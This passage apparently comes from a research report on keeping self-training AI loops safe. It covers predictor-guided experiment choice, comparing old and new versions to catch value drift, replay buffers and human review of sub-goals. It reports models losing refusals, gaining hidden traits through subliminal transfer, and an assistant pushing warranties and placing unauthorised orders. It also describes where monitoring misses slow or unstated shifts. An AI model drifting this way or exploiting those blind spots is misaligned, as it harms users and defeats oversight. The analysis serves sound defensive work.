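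Such a system could still help choose data by estimating which experiment would best distinguish between competing theories. It could also estimate each experiment's probability of causing harm, so that a safeguard could block those above a set limit. For the web assistant, the predictor would estimate what could be learned from visiting each shop, and people or a fixed program would decide which visits to make. Because training does not reward the predictor for the data that arrives, it does not directly encourage the predictor to steer the collection.

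However, if software automatically runs the highest-ranked experiment and trains the predictor on the result, the whole system behaves much like a knowledge-seeking agent, even though no single part is one. The predictor's forecasts can also influence the outcomes they predict, like the forecasts that biased the coin in performative prediction. Training the predictor to answer as if nobody would read the answer might help, but nobody can directly observe the correct answers to train it on. A large search over experiments will tend to find those whose value the predictor overestimates or whose danger it underestimates. Companies may also prefer agents because they get more done.

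The proposal remains useful for loops that only gather information, where a person can approve each batch of experiments. It suits the web assistant less well, because the assistant has to act to do its job and gets much of its data from practice. Bengio and colleagues present a research plan and do not report an experiment in which a full Scientist AI chooses its data safely.

### Comparing versions

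The most direct check is to give the old and new versions of the system the same prompts and compare what they do. Fixed safety tests have caught shifts this way, including the gradual decline in Absolute Zero and the sudden change in the customer-service agent. But these tests detect only the changes their designers thought to look for.

To find other changes, Pope and colleagues propose sampling many conversations from the old and new versions and using software to group them by topic. Another model labels each group, and the builders look for groups that come mostly from one version. If 90% of the texts in a group labelled "positive statements about geese" come from the new version, training has probably made it more positive about geese. The agenda reports no results, so the method has not yet been shown to catch unwanted changes.

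Chance will cause some false alarms. If the two versions behave identically, a group of 40 texts should split about evenly between them, with a standard error of about eight percentage points. A share of 90% is very unlikely, but among 200 such groups, about nine will differ from an even split by more than two standard errors. The builders should draw new samples for any suspicious group.

The experiments on hidden preferences show how a comparison can miss a shift. Nief and colleagues' student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under one system prompt and 0.9% under another, so builders need to test with the prompts they use in training and deployment. Kim and colleagues found no consistent rise in owl answers when they asked for an animal without listing options. Tests of general ability can also miss a shift, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues' models did as well as before on mathematics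 and following instructions.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss slow change. If the web assistant's builders accept any version whose refusal rate is at most one percentage point below the last one's, the rate can fall from 95% to 75% in 20 rounds without failing a check. They should also compare each version with the original release. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes learning the limits on drift from calibration data instead of choosing them by hand, which could help separate real shifts from normal variation.

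Inspecting the data cannot replace comparing behaviour. Kim and colleagues report that a language model searching the number lists for hidden traits did little better than chance. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* notes that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits will transfer, and that one effective remedy works only if the builder already knows the trait.

### Mixing in earlier data

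A training loop can keep a replay buffer, a set of examples from earlier rounds that it includes in each new training set. This mainly prevents problems rather than detecting them. Replay buffers are best known for reducing catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new tasks damages old skills. In one experiment that Pope and colleagues cite, a buffer of 1% of the earlier data preserved nearly all of a language model's performance on earlier tasks.

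Preserving skills is easier to demonstrate than preserving values. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that adding random harmless requests to the training set did not prevent the loss of refusals. Examples of good refusals might work better, but when Shao and colleagues added safety training afterward, it raised an Absolute Zero model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

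If the system decides which old examples to keep in the buffer, its past choices influence its later ones, which can strengthen a bias. Builders should instead choose the examples at random or have people select a fixed set.

### Human approval of new sub-goals

Shao and colleagues recommend human review of any attempt to change an agent's basic goals or safety limits, but did not test this. Review should work best when the change is written down. Someone reading a curriculum like ALAS's could reject a plan to collect examples of customers accepting warranties, or ask why the share of one kind of data had doubled. Review could also stop a sub-goal from replacing the objective it was meant to serve.

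People can't approve a change that the system never states. In the owl experiment, every written goal was harmless, and so was the hint "Excellent". NELL is another reason for caution, because its precision fell even though people regularly reviewed its proposed rules. Its failures were factual errors, not changes in values, but its reviewers faced a similar difficulty because most of the harm came from steps they weren't asked to approve.

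The web assistant's builders should therefore use approval to control the direction of the search, and comparisons to find out how training changed the assistant. They could keep a frozen copy of the first release and run it alongside every new version on the same simulated purchases, counting unwanted warranties, unauthorised orders and visits to favoured shops. If the assistant has a memory, they would run these tests more often than the loop retrains. If a count rises, they can return to an earlier version and retrain without the latest batches, then add the batches back one at a time to find the cause.
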